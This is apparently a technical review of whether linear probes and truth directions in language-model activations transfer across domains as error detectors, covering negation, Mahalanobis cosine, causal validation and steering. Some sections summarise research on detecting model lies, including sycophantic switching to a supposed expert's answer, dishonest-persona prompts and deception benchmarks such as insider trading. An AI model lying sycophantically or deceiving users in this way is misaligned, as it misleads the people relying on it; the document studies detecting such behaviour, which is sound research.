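Probes trained on affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" often fail on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". This looks like strong evidence against a general truth signal, because the two kinds of statement draw on the same facts. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, found that two directions can account for the failure. One, $t_G$, separates true from false statements of both kinds. The other, $t_P$, also separates them, but its sign flips when the statement contains a negation. A simplified version of this account is

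$$h \approx \mu + \tau\,t_G + \tau p\,t_P,$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation, $\tau$ is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and $p$ is 1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones.

For affirmative statements, the average true activation minus the average false one is $t_A = 2(t_G+t_P)$. For negated statements, the difference is $t_N = 2(t_G-t_P)$. If $t_G$ and $t_P$ are perpendicular, then

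$$t_A^\top t_N = 4\left(\|t_G\|^2-\|t_P\|^2\right).$$

A mean-difference probe trained on affirmative statements therefore works on negated ones if $t_G$ is longer than $t_P$. If $t_P$ is longer, the probe ranks false negated statements above true ones. Training on equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements prevents this, because $t_A+t_N = 4t_G$. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) uses this sum to compute the general direction and the difference $t_A-t_N$ to compute the polarity-dependent one.

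The balance between $t_G$ and $t_P$ changes with depth. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In layers 4 to 10, probes trained on affirmative statements had an AUROC near 0 on negated ones, meaning they ranked true and false statements almost perfectly in reverse. At layer 7, $t_P$ explained about 38% of the truth-related variation and $t_G$ about 10%. The shares were equal at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed. In the middle layers, $t_G$ became dominant and the probes transferred well. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional structure reflects a transitional stage in the model's processing, not a universal property. Testing at only one layer can therefore make a truth signal look far less general than it is.

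Bürger and colleagues built a detector from this analysis, and *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the procedure. It centres the activations, then fits a truth direction by least squares and a direction for affirmative or negated wording by logistic regression. It then projects each activation onto these two directions and classifies the resulting pair of numbers. The detector learns from simple labelled statements, but according to the authors' summary of *Truth is Universal*, it identified lies that a model told in more realistic scenarios with 95% accuracy, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression. An earlier version of that paper reported 82% for the detector.

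In a discussion of that summary, Bürger accepted that $t_G$ might itself be a combination of other features. If so, a new kind of text could change how those features combine, and the direction could fail as the affirmative probes did.

### From plain statements to question answering

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested whether probes trained on simple statements about six topics, including cities, inventors and chemical elements, also work on answers to questions. Probes on Llama-3.1-8B transferred to TriviaQA and to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. On MMLU, these probes generally had a higher AUROC than probes trained on MMLU itself, which would be unexpected if the signals were strictly task-specific. The MMLU probes may have overfitted, though, because they had about 4,000 training examples for activations with 4,096 coordinates.

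One experiment came close to the law firm's intended use. Bao and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each TriviaQA question and kept only those that the probe judged more likely true than false. This kept 80% of the answers and raised accuracy from 55.3% to 64.1%, which implies that the filter removed about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones. That is useful for a probe that had never seen a question, but most of the errors remained. Bao and colleagues did not compare the probe with an output-confidence baseline, which had accounted for much of the apparent transfer in Orgad and colleagues' experiments.

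They also argue that consistent truth directions appear only in more capable models. Probes trained on affirmative statements failed on negated ones for all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded for four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They counted any AUROC above 0.5 as success, which is a low bar. Layer choice may also have affected the comparison. For Llama-3.1-8B they used layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two truth directions evenly balanced in the instruction-tuned version, and probes at a later layer might have transferred better.

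### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* describes the most direct test of whether narrow training hides a general signal. The researchers compiled true and false statements of five types:

| Type | True example | False example |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides | A triangle has four sides |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes | Humans have 24 pairs |
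| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly | Peter Pan cannot fly |
| Ethical | A correct verdict on whether an act is wrong | The opposite verdict |

A language model wrote the statements for every type except the ethical one, and the researchers removed ambiguous cases by hand. They inserted each statement as Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's reply, averaged the layer-33 activations over the reply's tokens, and fitted a logistic probe for each type.

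The researchers added datasets for two kinds of lie. The first was sycophantic lying, in which the model agrees with a user against its own view. They asked the model a science question without context, then asked it again with a message from a supposed expert who favoured a different answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted that as a lie. The honest comparison used the same question and expert, but the expert favoured the model's original answer. In the second dataset, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user then expected falsehoods, so the researchers labelled true statements as lies and false statements as honest.

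Every probe scored above 0.95 on new examples of the kind it was trained on. Probes also transferred well among the five truth types. For instance, those trained on definitional statements reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. But probes scored only about 0.55 on both kinds of lie, although transfer to sycophancy was better in base models.

A probe trained on the dishonest-persona data scored about 0.28 on the five truth types, well below chance. True statements were labeled "lie" in its training data, so a probe that partly detected literal truth would also give true statements higher lie scores than false ones on other data. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) describes the same pattern in other studies, in which probes invert when the correlation between the label and some other property reverses.

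The researchers trained one probe on all the domains together, and it roughly matched the best individual probe in each domain. They concluded that domain-general directions exist.

That conclusion is sound for linear detection, but the general direction cannot simply represent literal truth, because it has to score false statements higher than true ones after an ordinary prompt and do the reverse after the dishonest-persona prompt. It must therefore include a component whose sign depends on the prompt, much as the sign of $t_P$ depends on negation. The probe may detect something closer to dishonesty in context than to error.

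The model could probably identify the claim that humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes as false, and in the sycophancy data it had just given a different answer. But when it recalls a statute incorrectly for the law firm, it may contain no signal that the answer is false. A probe's success on falsehoods the model can identify is therefore only indirect evidence that it will catch the statute errors.

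### Comparing probes by their scores

Azizian and colleagues had inferred separate truth directions from low cosine similarity between probes. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* replaces this measure with the Mahalanobis cosine similarity,

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test domain, which records how much they vary along each direction. The formula is equivalent to the ordinary correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Two probes with very different weights count as similar if they give similar scores to the same answers.

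A small example shows how far the two measures can diverge. Suppose activations on legal questions have only two coordinates. The first averages 2 for wrong answers and −2 for right ones, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. The second has the same average for both groups and a standard deviation of 0.1. With equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the total variance is $1+2^2=5$ along the first coordinate and 0.01 along the second. Let the legal probe be $w_L=(1,5)$, where the weight of 5 is an accident of fitting that does little harm because the second coordinate hardly varies. Let the trivia probe be $w_T=(1,-5)$. Their ordinary cosine similarity is

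$$\frac{1-25}{26}=-0.92,$$

so they appear to point in nearly opposite directions. Their Mahalanobis cosine similarity is

$$\frac{5(1)(1)+0.01(5)(-5)}{5(1)^2+0.01(5)^2}=\frac{4.75}{5.25}=0.90.$$

The Mahalanobis cosine better predicts how well a probe works on legal questions, since the trivia probe's AUROC there is 0.99. A biology probe with weights $(-1,5)$ would have an ordinary cosine of 0.92 with the legal probe but a Mahalanobis cosine of −0.90, and its AUROC on legal questions would be 0.01.

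Real activations are similarly lopsided. Those in Llama-3.3-70B have 8,192 coordinates, but most of the variation in the researchers' data lay along fewer than 100 directions. Differences between probes along the remaining directions hardly affect their scores but can dominate the ordinary cosine. Across pairs of domains, a linear fit on the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. Nearly perpendicular probes are therefore poor evidence of separate truth signals.

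Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, later showed why the fit is so close. AUROC depends on $d$, the standardised gap between a probe's average scores for right and wrong answers, through the bell-curve formula given earlier. If the two classes are equally common, and the new domain's own probe is nearly optimal and separates them very well, the Mahalanobis cosine is approximately $d/\sqrt{4+d^2}$. AUROC and the cosine rise with $d$ along similar S-shaped curves, so their plot against each other is nearly a straight line.

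The $R^2$ of 0.98 is therefore mostly a mathematical consequence of comparing linear probes rather than a discovery about truth. Ying and colleagues found almost the same fit, 0.976, for probes that classify gender. The fit was looser when they used mean-difference probes (0.79) or, in simulations, when one class was much rarer (0.84). The measure also requires a probe trained on labelled data from the new domain. A law firm with labelled legal answers could use them to compute its detector's AUROC directly, so the measure is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it.

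### Separating general from specific directions

A successful joint probe does not show how much of the truth signal the domains share. To find out, the researchers behind *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* developed a procedure called Stratified INLP. It builds on iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeatedly trains a probe and removes the direction it used:

1. Train a probe on all domains together. Its direction $v_1$ is the first general direction.
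2. Remove the component along $v_1$ from every activation, using the same formula as for ablation, and train a new joint probe on what remains. Repeat until there are five mutually perpendicular directions.
3. Do the same for groups of domains that still share information, such as the definitional, empirical and fictional statements.
4. After removing all these shared directions, train probes on one domain at a time to obtain directions specific to it.

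The first general direction correctly classified between 85% and 100% of examples, with the lowest accuracy on logical statements and the highest on insider trading, one of three additional deception benchmarks. The next four directions also worked across domains. Most of the directions from the last step were accurate in their own domain but close to chance in the others. The same model therefore has both general and specific directions. However, steering along a general direction slightly worsened the model's answers, while steering along most of the specific ones improved them.

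The number of directions is less informative than their behaviour. A logistic probe's direction is usually not parallel to the difference between the class averages, because the probe also accounts for how activations vary within each class. Removing the probe's direction therefore leaves part of that difference in the activations, where the next probe can detect it. Five general directions could reflect fewer than five underlying signals.

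A second experiment used LEACE, which changes activations as little as possible while preventing any linear probe from detecting a chosen property. The researchers erased one truth type at a time and then retrained all the probes. Probes for the erased type fell to chance, whereas the others remained nearly perfect in their own domains. Some of these still transferred well to certain domains but failed completely on others, depending on which type was erased. If all the types had depended on one shared direction, erasing one type would have damaged the probes for all of them.

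The researchers fitted a model of overlapping subspaces to these results and found that most of the signal lay in directions shared by three to six domains. They describe the structure as a patchwork and say that a lack of diverse training data only partly explains failed transfer. This partly supports the task-specific view, because trivia and law may not share a direction strong enough for a trivia probe to find.

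### Errors outside the training set

The researchers trained the joint probe in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* on examples from every domain they tested it on. Its success shows that one direction can work in all those domains, but it does not show that the direction will detect an unfamiliar kind of error.

The researchers themselves suggest that such a direction may be only a sum of specific ones, like the summed probes that worked for Azizian and colleagues. Suppose each of ten domains has its own error direction, perpendicular to the others, along which wrong answers differ from right ones by 8 standard deviations. If a probe adds up the ten directions, the gap between its scores for wrong and right answers is still 8 in every domain, but the standard deviation of those scores rises to $\sqrt{10}$. Its AUROC is $\Phi(8/\sqrt{20})=0.96$ in each of the ten domains and 0.5, or chance,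 in an eleventh.

*DRIFT* (2026), which is unrelated to Hussain and Kantarcioglu's detector of the same name, makes the stronger claim that its detector's features do not depend on the dataset, but on weaker evidence. The detector was trained on four datasets and had strong results on all four, but it could have done so by learning a separate cue for each. The paper's tests on datasets left out of training are better evidence. In these tests, detectors that read only the question were each trained on a single dataset and mostly had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.88 on the others.

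*Logical Consistency as a Bridge* (2026) reports less encouraging results for a simple probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on three datasets and tested on a fourth. The average of its F1 scores for right and wrong answers was 74 on TriviaQA but only 56 on MMLU. Guessing would score about 50 on balanced data. The calculation for Liu and colleagues' results suggests that three training datasets may be too few, but MMLU is closer than trivia to the range of professional questions a law firm might ask.

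Research on deliberate deception is similarly divided. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, improved AUROC by 0.032 with a single universal probe and by 0.108 when they chose the best probe for each type of deception afterwards. The larger gain is an upper limit, because a user would have to know in advance which type to expect. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, report that probes trained on 28 families of falsehood transferred to kinds of falsehood outside the training data and improved as the dataset grew.

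A probe trained on many subjects may still miss errors that arise from longer reasoning. Poulis and colleagues used only facts about which country a city is in and varied the number of steps needed to judge a statement. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country had an AUROC of only 0.57 on statements about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city statements scored 0.82, so the activations did contain a usable signal. In arithmetic, probes trained on two-step expressions scored below 0.65 on three-step ones. Part of the drop might come from statement length, which increased with difficulty. Even so, a detector trained on simple legal facts may miss mistakes in arguments that combine several of them.

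## The view that causally validated signals should transfer better

Training on varied data can make a detector rely less on cues specific to one subject, but it still relies on whatever correlates with errors across the training set. Another approach is to choose signals that cause errors. If an unfamiliar name leads a model to invent an answer, a detector that measures unfamiliarity should work wherever unfamiliar names have that effect. A detector that measures something merely associated with unfamiliarity, such as a longer answer, will work only where the two still occur together.

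This argument comes from statistics, where it has a precise form and strict conditions. A successful intervention on a language model meets only some of those conditions.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, consider an outcome $Y$, a list of possible predictors $X_1,\dots,X_p$, and several environments in which the predictors may behave differently. For an error detector, $Y$ would record whether an answer is wrong, the predictors would be features of the model's activations, and the environments might be trivia and law. A set of predictors $S^*$ is invariant if, in every environment $e$,

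$$Y^e = g(X^e_{S^*}, \varepsilon^e), \qquad \varepsilon^e \sim F_\varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon^e \perp X^e_{S^*},$$

where the function $g$ and the noise distribution $F_\varepsilon$ are the same everywhere, and the noise is independent of the predictors in the set. An equivalent statement is that

$$P(Y^e \mid X^e_{S^*}=x)$$

does not depend on $e$. Anyone who knows the values of these predictors learns nothing more about the outcome by also knowing the environment.

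Peters and colleagues show for linear models that the full set of direct causes of $Y$ is invariant if the environments differ only through interventions on variables other than $Y$ and the way $Y$ arises from its causes stays the same. Omitting a direct cause or replacing it with an indirect one can break the invariance. For the most part, they also assume that no hidden variable influences $Y$.

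Their gene data give an example of invariance. One gene's activity varied more in experiments that knocked out other genes than in observational data. After accounting for a second gene's activity, the researchers found no significant difference between the two kinds of data, which makes the second gene a plausible cause of the first gene's activity.

Invariant causal prediction looks for causes by testing whether each set of predictors has the same relationship to the outcome in every environment. It keeps only the predictors shared by all the sets that pass. This works only if the environments differ, because non-causal sets can pass as easily as causal ones when the environments are identical. Researchers who build error detectors want to reason in the opposite direction. They establish by intervention that a signal is a cause, then infer that it will keep predicting errors elsewhere.

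### A worked example

Suppose that half of the questions in domain A contain a name unfamiliar to the model. An internal flag $U$ marks these names and causes errors. The model answers wrongly 80% of the time when $U$ is on and 10% when it is off. Answer length $L$, recorded as long or short, matches $U$ 90% of the time but does not itself cause errors.

Out of 100 answers, 45 are wrong, and $U$ is on for 40 of them. It is also on for 10 of the 55 right answers. For a signal that is either on or off, with ties counting as half,

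$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\tfrac12\bigl(1+P(\text{on}\mid\text{wrong})-P(\text{on}\mid\text{right})\bigr),$$

which gives 0.85 for $U$. The same calculation gives 0.78 for $L$. On this evidence alone, length looks like a respectable error detector.

In domain B, a new prompt asks for one-sentence answers, so length no longer tracks unfamiliarity. The AUROC of $L$ falls to 0.5, while $U$ stays at 0.85. The theorem covers this kind of change, since it affects length but not how errors arise. An intervention in domain A would have identified the better signal, because switching $U$ off would have reduced errors and shortening the answers would not have.

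In domain C, the names are all familiar or irrelevant, and the errors come from arithmetic slips unrelated to $U$. Both signals score 0.5. This change is an intervention on $Y$, which the theorem's conditions exclude. Causal validation therefore protects a detector against changes that leave the mechanism of error intact, but not against a new mechanism. For the law firm, causal validation would help if legal errors also came from unfamiliar names, but not if they came from faulty inference.

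AUROC can fall even when the mechanism is intact. Domain D works like domain A, except that only 5% of questions contain an unfamiliar name. The error rate is still 80% with $U$ and 10% without it, as the theorem implies. But most errors now occur on familiar names, where $U$ is off, so its AUROC drops to 0.64. Invariance preserves the probability of error at each value of the signal, so a threshold chosen on that probability keeps its meaning. The detector's ability to rank answers, however, depends on how often the cause is present.

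A signal that does not cause errors can transfer better than one that does. Suppose a third signal, $R$, registers errors after the model has made them. It comes on after 70% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones, whatever the source of the error.

| Domain | $U$ (cause) | $L$ (companion of the cause) | $R$ (consequence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: original | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| B: length no longer tracks $U$ | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
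| C: errors come from arithmetic slips | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| D: unfamiliar names are rare | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

$R$ is the weakest detector in domain A but the only one that works equally well in all four domains. Removing it would not change any answer, so an intervention test would reject it. Experiments are needed to determine whether real models contain such a signal, and a model that cannot detect its own arithmetic slips would have no $R$ for them. But the theorem does not imply that causes transfer better than consequences.

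Results from tabular data also suggest some caution. *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) cites earlier work in which predictors restricted to causal variables were less accurate, although its own algorithm, which favours causal variables, lost little accuracy on six real datasets. *When Shift Happens* (2025) cites benchmarks in which standard methods such as boosted trees match or beat methods designed to generalize to new distributions. One possible reason it considers is that most variables in such tables are causes of the outcome, so a standard method would rely on causes anyway. This is less likely to be true of a language model's activations, which mix causes of an error with by-products and consequences, so selecting for causes might help more there.

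### Predicting errors from the mechanism of a correct answer

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) apply this reasoning to language models in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*. They argue that only features a model uses to produce its answers can reliably predict how it will behave on unfamiliar inputs.

They start from a simple account of how a model solves a task. In one task, the prompt gives a price range and asks whether an item's price falls within it. A correct solution needs two intermediate results: whether the price is above the lower bound and whether it is below the upper one. The researchers use distributed alignment search, the learned form of patching, to find the part of the activations that carries each result. They then copy that part from one prompt's activations into another's and check whether the answer changes as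 the account predicts.

Their main detector, counterfactual simulation, then works as follows:

1. Run the model on a new question and record its answer, along with the activations that carry the intermediate result.
2. Copy those activations into runs on several other questions that the model is known to answer correctly.
3. Measure how strongly these runs now give the answer that the account predicts from the copied result.

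If they do so reliably, the model was probably using its normal method on the new question, and its answer is probably right. The detector needs no examples of wrong answers, but it requires an extra run for every question used in the comparison.

The researchers tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct on five tasks, each with two kinds of altered prompt. The alterations included typing errors, a different currency, names from another language and distracting text. Counterfactual simulation was the best method in eight of the ten altered settings and raised average AUROC by about 14% over earlier methods. When the names in a pronoun-like completion task came from another language, counterfactual simulation scored 0.997, compared with 0.767 for output confidence and 0.607 for a probe on the last token of the prompt.

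A narrower comparison isolates the effect of causal location, because it uses the same kind of probe throughout and changes only where the probe reads. The averages of the reported AUROCs are:

| Where the probe reads | Original prompts | Altered prompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations that carry the intermediate results | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.12 |
| Last token of the prompt | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.17 |
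| Activations outside the identified mechanism | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.05 |

Probes on the causal activations were the most accurate after the change, but they still lost a good deal of accuracy. Their entire advantage over probes on the last token came from three tasks: the price ranges, the completion task and recall of facts about entities. On MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, and on an instruction-following task, the two probes scored within 0.002 of each other, probably because both read from the same place. MMLU resembles the law firm's questions more than the other tasks do, and Huang and colleagues know little about how the model solves it beyond how it picks an option.

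These results are encouraging for the causal view, but they were obtained under conditions where the theorem would predict them. Huang and colleagues altered only what was irrelevant to the solution and kept the structure of each task, whereas a move from trivia to law would change that structure. The features also differ from usual error signals because they represent the steps towards an answer, and the researchers validated them by changing which answer the model gave rather than how often it erred.

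Some features had strong effects on the answer but predicted its correctness poorly, particularly in earlier layers. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model computes these features easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly, which would make them poor detectors of errors even when the answer depends on them.

### Truth directions with larger causal effects

Some evidence suggests that a model with a truth signal will use it. In the toy transformer of Ravfogel and colleagues, true and false statements became separated only after the network had memorised individual facts, and the separation then improved the network's predictions. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, looked for such a signal in Llama-2 models with up to 70 billion parameters. They fitted directions to simple true and false statements about, for example, which country a city is in or which of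 two numbers is larger, and then tested the directions by intervention.

The test prompt showed the model Spanish words with English translations, each labelled TRUE or FALSE, and ended with an unlabelled one. The researchers added a truth direction to the activations at the end of a false statement, or subtracted it at the end of a true one. With $PD$ as the probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE, they measured the effect on false statements as

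$$\mathrm{NIE}=\frac{PD^-_*-PD^-}{PD^+-PD^-},$$

where $PD^-$ and $PD^+$ are the averages for false and true statements without intervention, and $PD^-_*$ is the average for false statements with it. A value of 0 means no effect. A value of 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labelled genuinely true ones. The measure for true statements is the mirror image.

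| Direction fitted on | Method | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, with negations | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| | Mean difference | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Larger numbers | Logistic regression | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.96 |
| | Mean difference | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| Probable and improbable text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
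| | Mean difference | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

None of these directions came from translations, so the results are also evidence that interventions transfer between subjects. Across the truth datasets, mean differences had larger effects than the other methods in seven of eight combinations of model and training data, often by a wide margin.

Part of that margin may come from how Marks and Tegmark set the strength of the intervention. They scaled each direction so that adding it would move the average false statement to the probe's score for the average true one. If $w$ is the probe's direction and $\Delta\mu$ the mean difference, the vector they add is

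$$\theta=\frac{w^\top\Delta\mu}{\|w\|^2}\,w,\qquad \|\theta\|=\|\Delta\mu\|\,|\cos(w,\Delta\mu)|.$$

For the mean-difference method, the shift applied to the activations is $\Delta\mu$ itself, and for any other direction it is shorter. A logistic probe at 60 degrees to the mean difference would have shifted the activations only half as far. Sadeghi and Becker, who equalised the disturbance to neutral text, also found that steering works best close to the mean difference, so the size of the shift is probably not the whole explanation.

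More important for transfer, the larger causal effects did not improve detection. Mean-difference probes classified statements from new datasets about as well as logistic probes in the 13B and 70B models, and worse in the 7B model. Adding "smaller than" comparisons to the number data made the probes more accurate on translations but made the 13B mean difference less effective at steering, reducing its effects from 0.71 and 0.79 to 0.26 and 0.53.

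The direction for probable text is a clear counterexample to the idea that a causal signal must transfer. Marks and Tegmark computed it from text that made no factual claims and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. In the 13B model, the mean-difference direction had effects of 0.70 and 0.54 on truth judgements. Probes trained on the same text detected truth poorly, and on some datasets did worse than chance.

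The correlation between probability and truth explains both results. For the 70B model, it was 0.95 on the translations used in the intervention, so a direction for probable text could be mistaken for a direction for truth. On negated translations it was −0.89, because a model assigns high probability to the word that makes "The Spanish word 'carne' does not mean" a false statement. An intervention test on ordinary translations would have validated a signal that points the wrong way on negated ones.

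### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

The flag $U$ in the worked example has a close counterpart in real models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, about nearly 35,000 basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then searched the sparse-autoencoder features at the last token of each name for one that separated known from unknown entities.

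For feature $j$ and entity type $t$, let $f$ be the share of names on which the feature is active. They chose the unknown-entity feature by

$$\arg\max_j\;\min_t\;\bigl(f^{\text{unknown}}_{j,t}-f^{\text{known}}_{j,t}\bigr),$$

and a known-entity feature by the reverse difference. Taking the minimum over types means that a feature has to work for players, films, cities and songs alike. The features that did this best were in the middle layers.

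Ferrando and colleagues also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity feature was active on 53% of the titles in the smaller Gemma model and 55% in the larger one, while the known-entity feature was active on 6% and 22%. As expected, the unknown-entity feature was active more often, but it did not activate on nearly half the titles. Some of these may have resembled titles in the training data. They also tested whether the features simply respond to improbable words, and found almost no correlation between activation and word probability.

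They then steered the chat version of the smaller model while it answered 100 questions about unknown entities, using ten random features at the same layer and strength for comparison. Adding the unknown-entity feature raised refusals to almost 100% for every entity type. Preventing the model from writing anything along that feature's direction sharply reduced refusals. Adding the known-entity feature slightly reduced refusals and in one example led the model to invent facts about a player who does not exist.

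The steering vector was about twice as long as the activation vector, so it may have caused activations that the model would never normally produce, a concern Grant and colleagues raise. Removing the direction is less open to that objection, and it had the opposite effect from steering, as expected if the signal is causal.

The researchers also found a plausible way that unfamiliarity could cause errors. Certain attention heads retrieve facts about an entity from its name, and they attend less to unknown names. Adding the unknown-entity feature to a known name reduced this attention, which would make recall harder. In the smaller Gemma model, the feature reduced attention significantly more than nine of ten random features did. In the larger model, it reduced attention significantly more than only one of ten, though the second-best unknown-entity feature did better.

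Ferrando and colleagues repeated the work on Llama 3.1 8B and found similar but weaker results. The unknown-entity feature was active on 76% of the new songs. Steering along it increased refusals, but steering along the known-entity feature did not reduce them. The same team ran this replication, so it is not an independent check.

The study has two limits as evidence about error detection. The interventions mainly changed whether the model answered, so they may not have lowered the error rate among the remaining answers. The researchers also predicted errors with a different feature from the entity features they had tested causally. They selected it by correlation, looking in an earlier chat model, Gemma 2B, for the largest consistent difference between right and wrong answers. This feature detected errors with an AUROC of 0.73 and tends to activate on text about undisclosed or undetermined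 facts.

The transfer from base to chat models is the result that best supports generality. Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders trained only on the Gemma 2 base model and selected the entity features in that model too, but those features also controlled refusals in the chat model. The researchers infer that further training repurposed an existing mechanism. The result shows that an internal signal can keep a causal role through substantial retraining. However, refusal is largely a product of that retraining, so the features' effect on it is not simply carried over from the base model. The result also doesn't establish whether a detector fitted to the base model would rank the chat model's errors correctly.

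### From one successful intervention to invariance

An intervention in domain A establishes that

$$P_A(Y\mid do(U=1))\neq P_A(Y\mid do(U=0)),$$

where $do(U=1)$ means that the researcher sets $U$ to 1 instead of waiting for it to occur. The theorem concerns a different quantity, $P_e(Y\mid X_{S^*})$, and requires it to be equal in every environment. The first statement says that the signal has some effect in one setting. It does not say that the effect is the same elsewhere, or that $U$ is the only direct cause.

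A signal that causes errors can become less predictive in a new domain if the errors also depend on a second cause. Suppose that unfamiliar names produce an 80% error rate when the model cannot reach the answer by elimination, and 20% when it can. In domain A, elimination never works, so switching $U$ on and off changes the error rate from 10% to 80%, and $U$ easily passes the causal test. In a new domain, elimination works for half of the questions. The error rate with $U$ falls to 50%, and its AUROC falls from 0.85 to 0.74. $U$ still causes errors, but a threshold set in domain A would greatly overstate the risk. To restore invariance, the detector would also have to measure whether elimination is possible.

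The theorem also assumes direct access to the causes, but a detector measures them through a direction in the activations. That measurement can become noisy in a new domain even if the causes still have the same effect.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) make the same point about the field as a whole in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*. In their example, a researcher changes some activations and the model refuses more requests. This supports the claim that the intervention changes refusals under the conditions tested, but not that the researcher has found the mechanism of refusal or that the effect will extend to new attempts to evade refusal.

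They also annotated 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that the wording of roughly half could suggest more than the evidence supported. They attribute this more to unsettled terminology than to unreliable findings, and the count depends on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes". The result is still a reason to check which intervention was used when a signal is described as causal, including for H-neurons and other proposed error signals.

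Joshi and colleagues propose to close the gap with the theory of transportability, which gives conditions under which a causal effect measured in one population holds in another. To apply it, a researcher has to specify which parts of the system differ between the two settings. For an error detector, this means knowing whether legal questions change only how often the known causes of error occur, or also introduce new ones. An intervention on trivia questions can't show this. A sample of the model's legal answers, marked right or wrong, would help, but as with the Mahalanobis cosine, the firm could then use that sample to test the detector directly.

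## The view that detecting errors and controlling them are separate matters

People who argue for causal validation assume that a signal's effect on errors is evidence of how well it will detect them. Some researchers doubt this, arguing that a signal can be an excellent detector without influencing the answer, and that a direction can change the model's behaviour and still detect errors poorly. If they are right, the law firm would learn little about its detector from an intervention test, and should judge it only by how well it separates right from wrong answers.

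### Why the best probe can be a poor lever

Suppose activations have two coordinates. The first averages 1 unit higher for wrong answers, but it also varies with the topic of the question, with a standard deviation of 2. The second carries the same topic variation and no information about errors. Each coordinate also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. The mean difference is $(1,0)$, and using it as a probe gives an AUROC of only 0.64 because the topic variation is large relative to the error signal. The best linear probe is roughly $(1,-0.98)$, which subtracts most of the topic variation and reaches an AUROC of 0.95.

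If later layers respond only to the first coordinate, the mean difference is still the better direction to push along. A push of the same length along the probe moves the first coordinate only about 70% as far, and the rest of the push moves the second.

Sadeghi and Becker give the general relation. If $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance of all the activations and $w=\Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$ is the optimal probe, then

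$$\Sigma_h w \propto \Delta\mu.$$

The probe is a filter that cancels irrelevant variation, while the mean difference, $\Delta\mu$, is the pattern that separates the classes. In the three models tested, the best probes for truthfulness and sentiment had AUROCs of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the mean difference. When both disturbed neutral text equally, the best truthfulness probe had only 21–64% of the mean difference's steering effect. The best sentiment probe steered about as well as the mean difference, so the gap in steering depends on the concept.

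### Seven models and no corrected answers

*Detection Without Correction* reports a much broader failure. The researchers tested seven models of 117 million to 7 billion parameters on 500 TriviaQA questions. They fitted probes at the last token of the prompt (position zero) and at the next four positions. They then took the difference between the average activations for wrong and right answers, added it at position zero in the layer where the probe worked best, and let the model answer. They tried six strengths, from −3 to +3 standard deviations.

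None of the 42 combinations of model and steering strength corrected any answers. Steering at the final layer also failed, as did sampling answers instead of always choosing the most probable token.

The probes were not strong detectors either. The researchers compared them with output confidence, measured as the probability of the answer adjusted for its length:

| Model | Parameters | Probe AUROC | Confidence AUROC |
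|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 117M | 0.677 | 0.645 |
| Pythia-160M | 160M | 0.583 | 0.575 |
| Pythia-410M | 410M | 0.668 | 0.711 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 1.4B | 0.726 | 0.749 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5B | 0.705 | 0.730 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 6.9B | 0.660 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7B | 0.671 | 0.752 |

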